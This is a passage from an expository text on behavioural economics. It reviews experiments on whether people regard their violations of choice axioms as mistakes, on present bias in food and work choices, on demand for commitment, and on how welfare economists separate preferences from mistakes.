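Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not keep it once she understood the axiom and her choices. They assume that decisions in the third stage better express what people want, because participants then have strictly more information. In the notation used earlier, the lotteries *S* stay the same, and *k₁* is *k₀* plus having seen the conflict.

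### What the control axioms rule out

Participants might accept a rule to save effort, avoid responsibility or go along with the experimenter, rather than because they think it is a good rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore added a reversed version of each axiom, which they call a control axiom. Under reversed transitivity, for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C instead of A. The controls looked like the real axioms, were mixed among them in random order and carried the same kind of payment.

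Participants accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 10% of the time. About two thirds of participants never accepted a control. When people had accepted both an axiom and its reverse and later gave up only one, it was the reverse in 89% of cases. This is good evidence that they were selective about which rules they accepted.

The controls do not rule out every kind of pressure. A participant who wants to look sensible will accept the sensible rule and refuse the absurd one, just as someone who sincerely wants to follow the axiom would.

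Participants who had accepted an axiom were no more likely to follow it than those who had refused it. They broke it 30% of the time, against 24%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The third stage produced 468 conflicts between an accepted axiom and a participant's choices. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these conflicts, dropped the axiom in 13%, left the inconsistency in 37%, and made some other change in 3%.

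The results differed greatly between the axioms. First-order stochastic dominance requires people to choose one lottery over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching some amount. Under branch independence, if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with the same alternative in both should not change the choice. Consistency, in this experiment, means making the same choice when the same question is repeated.

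| Axiom | Violations | Lotteries changed to fit | Axiom dropped | Left inconsistent | Lotteries changed to fit the control (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% (22) |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% (7) |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% (8) |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% (29) |
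| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% (16) |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% (124) |

The overall figure of 47% therefore depends on how many questions the experimenters asked about each axiom. Two fifths of the violations were of stochastic dominance, and participants corrected those least often. The choices between $10 and $13.50 come from the same experiment. Nielsen and Rehbeck report in the online appendix to *When Choices Are Mistakes* that 37 people who had accepted independence violated it in those choices. Eleven of them changed their lotteries to fit the axiom, four gave up the axiom and 21 changed neither.

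Tiredness may explain some of the conflicts that people left unresolved. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40% at their last, though the difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. People may also accept a rule in general and still want an exception, just as someone who believes in keeping promises may break one without giving up the principle.

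### Risk aversion before and after revision

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and never stated the axioms to them. They presented the same choice in several forms. For instance, a plan could appear as two gambles in a row or as the equivalent single gamble. When a student's answers differed, they showed her both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing in both situations. She could then change one answer, both or neither. Some screens were placebos, showing pairs of answers that already matched.

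Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. They changed their answers 46% of the time when they conflicted, but only 1.9% of the time on the placebo screens. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, inconsistencies between forms fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and intransitive choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students' choices at a later stage of a plan depended on whether they had turned down a safe investment themselves to get there. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues accept that these students may really care about what they gave up.

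The main purpose of the study was to measure risk aversion, which financial advisers need to know when they recommend investments. Benjamin and colleagues used the standard formula

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where *c* is the amount a person can spend each year and a higher γ means greater risk aversion. In one version of the survey, the first decision was between $100,000 a year for certain and, if the student invested safely later on, an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000. Someone with a γ of about 1.58 would find these equally good. The students' first answers implied a typical γ of about 0.67, which makes the gamble worth as much as a certain $106,000 or so. Such a student should take it.

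Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in average risk aversion over the two sessions, although their estimates are imprecise. The variance of the random errors in students' answers fell by about 70%. Students chose the riskier options slightly more often as the procedure went on, by about 0.4 percentage points per stage, which is compatible with an unchanged γ. If most students really preferred the gamble, random errors would mostly have pushed them towards the safe option, so removing the errors would produce riskier choices. This explanation depends on the formula describing the students' preferences well.

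An adviser choosing one investment plan for all the students might therefore have done nearly as well using their first answers as their revised ones, but the first answers would have been much less reliable for advising an individual student.

It is less clear that the students uncovered preferences they already had. When asked why they had revised, they chose "I made a mistake when I first chose" 46% of the time and "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" 38% of the time. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that deliberation helped students understand their preferences better, but it could equally mean, as the wording suggests, that the questions changed those preferences.

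If revision brings people closer to a settled preference, their answers in the two sessions should also agree more after revision than before. Among students who faced the same amounts of money in both sessions, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. This is some support for a settled preference, but the gain is small compared with the fall in inconsistencies within the sessions. Much of the effect of revising was to make students' answers within a session consistent with each other.

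### Which axioms people correct

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis on the original data and got the same figures. They then corrected the original tests, which had treated every decision as independent and so counted a participant with many violations many times. They also checked, for each axiom separately, whether people changed their lotteries to fit the axiom more often than to fit its control.

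Participants revised their choices more often when they had violated the axiom than when they had violated its reverse for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues found no reliable difference for the other four axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck's earlier online study of 500 participants similarly found no difference for independence, as people changed their lotteries in 31% of violations of the axiom and 31% of violations of its reverse.

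Some of the four null results are more informative than others. As the table above shows, participants corrected 79% of their consistency violations, the highest rate for any axiom. The result was still null because hardly anyone had accepted the reversed rule, which left only seven violations of it for comparison. For branch independence, there were eight. These are too few to show whether people regard their violations of either axiom as mistakes. The evidence against a revision effect is much better for independence, because the online study supplied hundreds of violations of both the axiom and its reversed rule.

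Bayle and colleagues then ran a preregistered test of the irrelevant-alternatives axiom on 451 new participants in the United States. In the original study, a single choice could conflict with several others, so they altered some of the lotteries to give each conflict its own pair of choices. The result replicated. On average, people who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations by changing their lottery choices, compared with 7% for the reversed rule.

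This confirms the difference but not its original size. In the laboratory, by the same measure, participants had corrected 71% of their violations of the axiom and 17% of their violations of the control. The new participants were surprisingly willing to accept the reversed rule, which would give them the lottery they had just rejected: 51% did so, compared with 12% in the laboratory. Many probably did not understand what they were accepting, and a conflict between people's choices and a rule they misunderstood is weak evidence of what they want.

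### Intentional violations and the fear of regret

The experiments so far gave participants little reason to break an axiom on purpose. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, deliberately used lotteries that do. A computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the number determines what each of two lotteries pays:

| Numbers | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
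|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Adding up the columns gives the chance of each prize. Lottery 1 has an 18% + 20% = 38% chance of paying nothing, a 42% chance of paying €9 and a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 2 has a 42% chance of paying nothing, an 18% + 20% = 38% chance of paying €9 and a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 dominates Lottery 2 because it gives a higher chance of winning at least €9 (62% against 58%) and the same chance of winning €30. Its average payout is also higher, at €9.78 against €9.42.

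Now suppose the participant will compare her prize with what the other lottery would have paid. If she picks Lottery 1, she faces a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing she could have had €30. With Lottery 2, the worst case is getting €9 when she could have had €30, a loss of €21. She would miss out on €9 more often with Lottery 2 (42% of the time, against 18%), but she may not mind small losses much.

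Let *R*(*d*) be how much it hurts to have missed out on *d* euros. The expected regret is

- 0.18 · *R*(9) + 0.20 · *R*(30) for Lottery 1;
- 0.42 · *R*(9) + 0.20 · *R*(21) for Lottery 2.

If regret is proportional to the missed amount, so that *R*(*d*) = *d*, expected regret is 7.62 for Lottery 1 and 7.98 for Lottery 2, and she should still choose Lottery 1. If regret grows faster than the missed amount, the order can change. With *R*(*d*) = *d*², for example, expected regret is about 195 for Lottery 1 and 122 for Lottery 2. A person who wants to avoid regret can then choose the dominated lottery even if she knows the exact probabilities. When Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered the same choice with smaller prizes in 1992, 42% of 90 people took the dominated lottery.

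Whether this makes the choice rational depends on what counts as an outcome. Stochastic dominance compares only amounts of money. If someone counts regret as part of what she gets, her outcomes differ from the ones in the table, and she has little reason to follow a rule about money alone.

Herweg and colleagues ran their main experiment with 237 participants in Bonn, using Nielsen and Rehbeck's three-stage design. They tested four axioms: stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires people to treat lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities alike. They classified a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the axiom and had changed her lottery choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up refusing the axiom and still breaking it.

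Of the 948 patterns of behaviour (237 people, four axioms each), 59% involved no violation and about 16% were too ambiguous to classify. The remaining 25% were violations, of which about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations and mistakes were about equally common for stochastic dominance, but intentional violations were more common for the other three axioms.

Herweg and colleagues also tried to classify each participant, but more than half did not fit any of their categories. They report that 52% of the rest broke at least one axiom intentionally, 24% broke axioms only by mistake and 24% broke none. The 52% amounts to 55 people, somewhat under a quarter of the whole sample.

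### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who gets to revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revision only to people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it. Their count therefore left out anyone who rejected the axiom at the start, broke it and would willingly have broken it again. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse criticised this in 2025, and Herweg and colleagues let everyone revise everything. When Herweg and colleagues recalculated their results using only people who had first accepted the axiom, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom.

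| Share of clear violations that were intentional | All participants | Only those who first accepted the axiom | Plain list of prizes (112 other participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% | no violations |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% | 83% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% | 87% |

Including everybody introduces the opposite problem, because participants count as having made a mistake only if they change an answer. A participant who broke an axiom and then left all her answers alone counts as an intentional violator if she had refused the axiom at the start, and as ambiguous if she had accepted it. In about 71% of the intentional cases, people had refused the axiom at the start and then refused it again, which a tired participant could do without thinking.

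People in these experiments may also refuse an axiom they agree with. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who expects to follow a rule anyway has little to gain by letting it choose for her. She may also like to make her own choices. In 29% of intentional cases, people first accepted the axiom and later gave it up. These cases are more convincing evidence of rejection, since the participants changed their minds after seeing what the axiom required.

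**The control axioms** may have affected the results they were meant to check. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made the real axioms too attractive, and Herweg and colleagues add that the absurd rules may have made the sensible ones look better by contrast. In the Bonn experiment, which had no controls, acceptance averaged only 61%. Transitivity offers the best comparison because both experiments explained it with the same picture, and its acceptance fell from 83% with controls to 68% without them. The missing controls may not explain the whole drop, because the Bonn experiment was also in German and replaced the word "rule" with "choice assistant", partly so that participants would not feel obliged to obey.

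The way the lotteries appeared on screen also mattered, though not quite as regret theory predicts. Herweg and colleagues showed some participants the table and others a written list with the same information. The table did not produce more violations, as it should have if regret were behind them, since it makes missed prizes easier to see. Another 112 people got a plain list of prizes and probabilities, which did not show what one lottery would pay when the other paid nothing. Nobody chose a dominated lottery in this version, but violations of transitivity and branch independence became more common, and the share that counted as intentional stayed high.

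So something other than a visible risk of regret must explain many of the intentional violations. For stochastic dominance, the plain list may have removed a good reason for choosing Lottery 2, or it may have made it obvious that Lottery 2 was worse. Each participant saw only one format, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations. A researcher could show the same person both formats side by side and ask which choice she stands by.

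Participants may also revise because they think they should look consistent. Very few students in Benjamin and colleagues' study said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, and more of them gave that reason for keeping a conflict (3%) than for resolving one (1%). The placebo screens show that students did not change their answers merely because someone asked, but they do not rule out a desire to look consistent, since a student with that desire would also have left matching answers alone.

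Another hint of deference comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, in which participants took a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants who scored below average resolved 36% of their violations of the independence axiom by changing their lottery choices to fit it, and 17% by dropping the axiom. Those who scored above average were about as likely to drop the axiom (30%) as to change their choices (27%). If careful thought led people to follow independence, the higher scorers should have changed their choices to fit it more often. One participant wrote that the conflicting choices were the ones that "troubled me most", and switched them all to what the rule would pick. People who hardly care which lottery they get may be glad of a rule that makes the choice for them.

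Explicit arguments can have the opposite effect. Humphrey and Kruse (2024, 2025) repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment with more people and real payments. They tested Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of independence, which says that a result two options share should not affect the choice between them. Many participants still violated the principle after reading the case for it. An earlier version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that a systematic violation even emerged after participants had read the arguments, where there had been none before. This counts against the idea that people break the principle only because nobody has explained it to them. It also means that researchers can affect how many violations appear by choosing what participants read.

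### Violations that people cannot see

People can only correct a conflict they recognise. Bayle and colleagues suggest this is why people corrected violations of transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which involve simple comparisons, more readily than violations of axioms that mix several lotteries together. They acknowledge that the lotteries also differed between axioms. For instance, in two of the three transitivity questions, one option was clearly better than the others, so a violation was probably a slip that was easy to notice.

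One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions about stochastic dominance shows how hard it can be to see a violation:

| Line on screen | Lottery A: prize (probability) | Lottery B: prize (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $2 (10%) | $2 (5%) |
| Middle | $16 (5%) | $3 (5%) |
| Bottom | $19 (85%) | $19 (90%) |

B dominates A. Both lotteries give a 90% chance of at least $16, and B gives a better chance of at least $3 (95% against 90%) and of $19 (90% against 85%). A seems attractive to someone reading line by line because its middle prize is $16 and B's is $3. Herweg and colleagues compare questions like this one to optical illusions.

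Only 18 of the 55 people who had accepted the axiom and chosen A changed their lottery, although it is hard to think of a good reason for choosing A. Twelve gave up the axiom, and 25 left the conflict as it was. The picture that explained the axiom may be part of the reason so few changed their lottery, because it showed mixtures of coloured circles and participants had to work out how these related to $2, $16 and $19.

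If two thirds of people do not correct a choice that is almost certainly a mistake, keeping a violation is weak evidence that they intended it. This affects both Herweg and colleagues' figure of 70% and the conclusion that people reject independence. A correction is somewhat better evidence of a mistake, at least when the person can see the conflict and has no reason to please anyone. Even then, she may only be settling a choice she hardly cares about.

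An experimenter could check that participants understand the rule before letting them revise their choices. She might show them several pairs of choices by an imaginary person, ask which pairs break the rule, and analyse separately the participants who can tell. Bernheim and co-authors' 2026 tests of error detection, in welfare economics, are also relevant to whether people can recognise their own mistakes. If someone passes such a check, sees that her own choices conflict and still keeps both, there is much better reason to think she means them.

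## Choosing in advance and choosing on the spot

Reconciliation presents someone with two conflicting choices at once, whereas a plan and the later action that conflicts with it may be days apart. Suppose a woman decides after lunch on Monday to have an apple on Friday afternoon, but then takes a chocolate bar instead. Economists usually treat Monday's choice as the reflective one. On Monday neither snack is within reach, so she can compare their consequences from the same distance, and after lunch she isn't craving either. But economists disagree about which choice should count in judging someone's welfare, and Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, call the habit of favouring long-run preferences "simply tradition".

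Ordinary records of behaviour rarely show that someone has broken a plan. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) points out that a plan someone abandons cannot be observed from her actions. A shop's till, for example, records the chocolate bar she bought but not the apple she meant to have. Researchers therefore ask people to choose ahead of time, then let them choose again when the moment comes.

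### The model of present bias

*Present bias* means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that people reverse an earlier plan when its moment comes. Economists usually describe it with the beta-delta model, in which a person values a course of action at

*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …).

Here *u*₀ is the benefit or cost today, *u*₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The factor *δ* stands for ordinary impatience, which reduces the weight by the same proportion with each further day. The factor *β* reduces the weight of everything after today by the same proportion, however far off it is. Someone with a *β* of 1 has no present bias.

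Suppose *β* is 0.7 and *δ* is 1. A snack gives the woman 6 units of enjoyment when she eats it and takes away 8 units the next day.

- On the spot, she values it at 6 − 0.7 · 8 = 6 − 5.6 = 0.4, so she takes it.
- A day earlier, she values it at 0.7 · 6 − 0.7 · 8 = 4.2 − 5.6 = −1.4, so she plans to refuse it.

When she plans, both the enjoyment and the harm lie in the future, so *β* multiplies both and does not affect which is larger. Within the model, this is the reason to trust the plan. She will break it whenever *β* is below 0.75 (6/8). Ordinary impatience cannot produce this reversal, because with *β* = 1 the snack is worth 6 − 8*δ* on the spot and *δ*(6 − 8*δ*) a day earlier, and these always have the same sign.

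Echenique and Tserenjigmid distinguish naive people, who expect to carry out their plans, from sophisticated people, who foresee that they won't. If the woman is sophisticated, she might leave her purse at home on Friday.

A planner who misjudges her own enjoyment can behave the same way. Suppose the snack makes the woman only 5 units worse off the next day, so that it is worth eating even without present bias. Having just had lunch, she expects only 4 units of enjoyment from it, so she values it at 0.7 · (4 − 5) = −0.7 and plans to refuse it. On Friday she is hungry, finds that it is worth 6 units of enjoyment after all, and takes it. Her choices look the same to an observer as before, but this time her mistake was planning to refuse the snack.

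### Snacks, hunger and films

To tell misjudgement from present bias, Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, controlled when people were hungry. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free apple, banana, chocolate bar or salty snack. Everyone chose a week ahead, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. The researchers also told them at which of these two times the snack would arrive, which made four groups of 50. When the researchers came back, they said they didn't know what anyone had chosen and let people pick again.

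| When planning | When the snack came | Planned fruit | Fruit planners who switched | Took fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% | about 30% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% | about 18% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% | about 12% |
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | about 8% |

Only about one in twenty of those who had planned an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Some participants felt they ought to take their original choice, and the researchers had to reassure them that they could have anything, so the table may understate how many wanted to switch.

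Hungry people were 18 to 22 percentage points less likely than full people to plan on fruit for the same future moment. Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap, meaning that people find it hard to imagine being in a bodily state other than their current one. People did partly allow for their future state, since they planned less fruit for an afternoon when they would be hungry.

Misjudged hunger cannot explain the first row of the table, because these people were full both times and could predict their later appetite from their current one. Yet most of those who had planned to eat fruit switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is, because they have it, but they demand that their later selves show restraint they won't show now.

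Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, had people choose several films either all at once or one at a time. Those who chose all at once, and so would see some of the films only later, picked more highbrow ones. In a second experiment, people choosing all at once leaned towards tickets for a future prize draw over instant-win tickets. Present bias would produce both results, but a preference for variety could also contribute. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, had found that people pick a more varied set when they choose several items together than when they choose each one just before consuming it. People might therefore include a highbrow film only because their other choices are comedies. The Amsterdam experiment avoids this problem because each person planned a single snack.

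### Work and money

Many experiments on present bias offer people a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. Someone may take the money now because she doubts that the experimenter will pay later. She may also not plan to spend it today, or she may be able to borrow, so her choice reveals little about when she wants to enjoy things. Choices about when to work are more informative, because people can't use saving or borrowing to move the effort to another day.

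Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, had students at Berkeley divide tedious tasks between two dates a week apart. The tasks were transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris. In the first week, students decided how many tasks to do in the second week and how many in the third. In the second week they decided again, this time with some of the work due that day. They knew from the start that they would have to carry out one of their decisions, chosen at random. Those who completed the seven-week study received $100, however they had divided the work.

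When the 80 students in the main analysis chose in advance, they assigned an average of 26.6 tasks, out of a possible 50, to the earlier date. When that date arrived, they chose only 24.1, a drop of 9%. A *β* of 1 means no present bias, and the students' estimated *β* was 0.89 for tasks and 0.97 for a parallel set of choices about cash. The 2015 journal version reports the same contrast.

The students might have cut back for other reasons, and Augenblick and colleagues designed the experiment to check several. Everyone did ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so they knew what the work was like and had just done the same amount of it each time they chose. Few were short of time, since on average they decided eight hours before the deadline. Students might also have found the tasks harder than they had expected. The researchers varied how many later tasks each earlier task would save,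 so that they could estimate how quickly the work became unpleasant separately from *β*. They still found present bias when they made the estimate for each week on its own. However, students made the advance decisions in the laboratory and the later ones online, so their surroundings changed along with the timing.

The average also hides differences between students. By individual estimates, 56% were present-biased about work, but 29% chose to do more work on the day itself than they had planned. Present bias cannot explain the second group's choices. Perhaps some of them had an unexpectedly free afternoon, or wanted to get the work over with.

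The experiment may understate present bias, because each decision a student made on the day had only a 9% chance of being the one that counted, so even then the work was not certain. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing two days ahead and again when the work was about to start. He found far greater present bias when the decision was certain to take effect.

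### Food at the door

Sadoff and colleagues ran a free grocery delivery scheme with two shops in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Unlike participants in a laboratory, the 389 customers did not know they were being studied. Each filled a $10 basket from a list of 20 foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later the delivery person brought the basket, along with some extra items from the same list, and unexpectedly offered to swap up to four items.

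When customers could not rule out swaps in advance, 46% made at least one. On average, a basket lost about 0.2 fruit and vegetable items and gained about 60 calories, on a total of roughly 3,000. These changes were small because most customers swapped nothing and those who did swap seldom swapped much.

Customers altered 203 baskets, and fewer than half of these changes look like giving in to temptation. The share of fruit and vegetables fell in 96 baskets, as present bias would lead one to expect, but rose in 16 and stayed the same in 91, as when someone exchanges a tomato for a carrot. Random changes of mind could account for many of the other 107 changes, but they would not produce 96 falls and only 16 rises.

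In Chicago, customers might have been rejecting bruised fruit, since all the fruit and vegetables there were perishable and none of the snacks were. Sadoff and colleagues added a replication in Los Angeles with mostly perishable foods of both kinds, including sweet bread from the shop's bakery, and the shift away from fruit and vegetables was nearly as large. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2023) instead measured people's focus on the present with two questions that had real rewards. The answers strongly predicted what people bought and ate.

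### Wanting to be held to a plan

If the woman in the example changed her mind for a good reason, she would want to be free to do so again, but if she regards Friday's chocolate as a lapse, she may want someone to stop her. Economists therefore treat demand for commitment, which is a willingness to give up future options, as a sign that people side with their earlier choice.

Before the second half of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let students decide whether their advance decision or their later one would have a 90% chance of counting. When neither option cost anything, 47 of the 80 committed by favouring the advance decision. On its own, this is weak evidence, because 80 coin flips could easily give 47 heads. The students also did not feel strongly about the choice, since 91% preferred flexibility when commitment cost 25 cents and 90% preferred commitment when flexibility cost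 25 cents. But their choices do not look random, because the students who committed when it was free had behaved differently two weeks earlier. They had cut the work due that day by 3.6 tasks, against 0.9 for the others, and their *β* was 0.84, against 0.97.

The grocery customers showed the opposite pattern. When offered the chance to rule out swaps at a later delivery, 53% took it, including 44% of those who had swapped before and 60% of those who hadn't. Sadoff and colleagues conclude that the people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. Another possible explanation is that customers who wanted none of the extra items last time had no reason to ask for them again, and the study counted declining them as demanding commitment. How the researchers made the offer may also have mattered. In Chicago, where they asked by phone whether to bring extra items, 34%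 committed. In Los Angeles, where they asked in person whether customers wanted to stick to the order they had just placed, 78% committed at least once.

The most persuasive evidence of demand for commitment comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones to record their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube. A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit once they reached it. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

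Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give a reason to doubt evidence of this kind. They found that people may accept a commitment because they choose carelessly or think the experimenter wants them to, rather than because they expect to lack self-control. Careless errors don't cancel out here, because someone who has no use for a commitment can err only by accepting it, which looks like demand for commitment.

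Allcott and colleagues reply that Carrera's team studied a single offer of an unfamiliar contract, whereas their own participants set and kept limits for 12 weeks. People who used the limits more also tended to show other signs of wanting to cut down. A separate measure used a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which people reduced their use. When comparing this bonus with a fixed payment, 24% put a higher value on the bonus and explained that they wanted the extra motivation to cut down. This evidence is a good answer to the concern that people chose carelessly, but a less complete answer to the concern that they felt pressure, because the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched their stated ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

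A further difficulty, which better data would not remove, is that a decision to commit is itself made in advance. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, so participants were always deciding about tomorrow, and nobody asked them to approve a limit at the moment it cut them off. It is hardly surprising that people choosing in advance favour the limits. Still, people who renew a limit after weeks of being cut off know what that is like, which someone making a first plan may not.

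Wanting a commitment also does not show that it will help. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2014) found that students strongly wanted to set themselves deadlines, but that the deadlines did not seem to make them complete more tasks.

### When the earlier choice is not the better one

Sobel's ice-cream test justified better conditions for choice when they help people know what the options are like. By that standard, someone planning calmly in advance can be worse placed than someone choosing on the spot. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by George Loewenstein, Drazen Prelec and a colleague in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate. They underestimated how curious they would become, though they had no false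 beliefs about chocolate.

Strong feelings can also mislead. Loewenstein argued in *Out of Control* (1996) that people experiencing intense hunger, craving and similar states often knowingly act against their own interest. In a more recent study, which the Psychonomic Society describes in *You are not yourself when you're hungry*, some people fasted for ten hours before choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Hunger made them less willing to wait for both food and other rewards. Being hungry may help a person judge how good a chocolate bar would be, but it doesn't help her judge the value of a reward she can't eat.

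Distance and calm are therefore separate conditions that an experimenter can provide independently. In the Amsterdam study, some employees planned a snack while hungry, for an afternoon when they would be hungry again. They knew what that hunger would feel like, and no snack was about to arrive. Of this group, 22% planned to have fruit, compared with 44% of those who planned for the same afternoon on a full stomach. The 22% figure is probably the better estimate of what the employees would choose on reflection for a hungry afternoon.

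New information can justify a reversal too. A student who put 30 tasks on Wednesday may learn on Tuesday that she has an exam on Thursday. New information should lead some people to do less on the day and others to do more, so it cannot easily explain a shift that is mostly in one direction, though it can still explain any one person's change of mind. An experimenter could distinguish new information from present bias by asking everyone to choose a third time, the evening before. Someone who has learned about an exam will have changed her answer by then, whereas present bias should have little effect until the work is due.

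Even a shift in one direction may come from systematically wrong forecasts. People who always expect more free time next week will keep putting work off, though each week turns out as busy as the last. *Why Do We Procrastinate? Present Bias and Optimism* reports an experiment that separates this from present bias by giving people information about their own past choices. People who are too optimistic can use the information to correct their forecasts and plan more realistically, while people whose forecasts are already right have nothing to correct, however present-biased they are. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of broken plans and were consistent with optimism. When optimism is the source, the error is in the plan, and holding people to it would not correct their forecasts.

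Finally, a planner may be too strict. She gives up nothing when she plans, so it is easy to promise too much. The beta-delta model rules this out by assuming that she correctly predicts how much she will enjoy each option and what she will have to give up for it. Commitment experiments often make the same assumption. When Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the social media use they studied, they mean use beyond what people would have chosen in advance. If some people's plans were too strict, this figure overstates the harm.

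One way to check is to ask people afterwards, when they no longer face the temptation or the effort. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that participants with access to the limits were less likely to say that they used their phones for longer than they intended or lost sleep because of them. Their overall well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance. People who received the bonus cut their use by 56 minutes a day, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Neither group became clearly happier or more satisfied with life. The reductions lasted only weeks, so larger benefits might take longer to appear, but so far people's reports support their plans only modestly.

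## How welfare economists separate preferences from mistakes

Economists usually judge whether a policy helps people by looking at what they choose, which requires no further theory of what is good for them. This doesn't work for the woman in the previous section, who planned on Monday to have an apple but took a chocolate bar on Friday. A tax that put her off chocolate would help her if we judge by her plan, but harm her if we judge by what she took.

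Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a standard for such cases in *Nudge* (2008), a book about steering people's choices without taking away options. They wrote that nudges, such as a well-chosen default, should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) explains that welfare ultimately matters, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. He accepts that the phrase may be ambiguous, since people can judge differently before and after a nudge.

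*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes an example from Sunstein in which Mary is enrolled by default in a Bronze health plan, which costs less and covers less than Silver or Gold. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. But if she would have been just as content with Gold had it been the default, then both defaults meet the standard, and an official cannot use her judgement to choose between them.

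Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their phrase. Hausman (2022) objects in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that the phrase relies on stable preferences that behavioural economists have not found. Economists who still want to measure welfare by choice need a rule for deciding which of Mary's choices count.

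### Rankings that hold in every frame

The best-known rule comes from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009). Economists can treat choices as evidence of some underlying aim, or define welfare directly in terms of choice. Bernheim and Rangel do the second, so they never have to work out Mary's underlying aim.

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is the frame, which they call an ancillary condition. A frame is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the economist does not count as part of what the person gets. Typical frames are defaults, the order of a list and the time of the decision. In the notation used earlier, *X* is *S*, and *d* is only part of *k* because Bernheim and Rangel do not treat hunger as a frame. A meal gives a hungry person something different from what it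 gives someone who isn't hungry, so they include hunger in the description of the options.

To decide what belongs to the frame, they imagine someone else choosing on the person's behalf. A car's colour belongs to the option because it stays the same whoever chooses the car. The description "chosen by Mary on Friday" is no longer true if an official chooses for her, so the timing belongs to the frame. They accept that other economists may distinguish options from frames differently.

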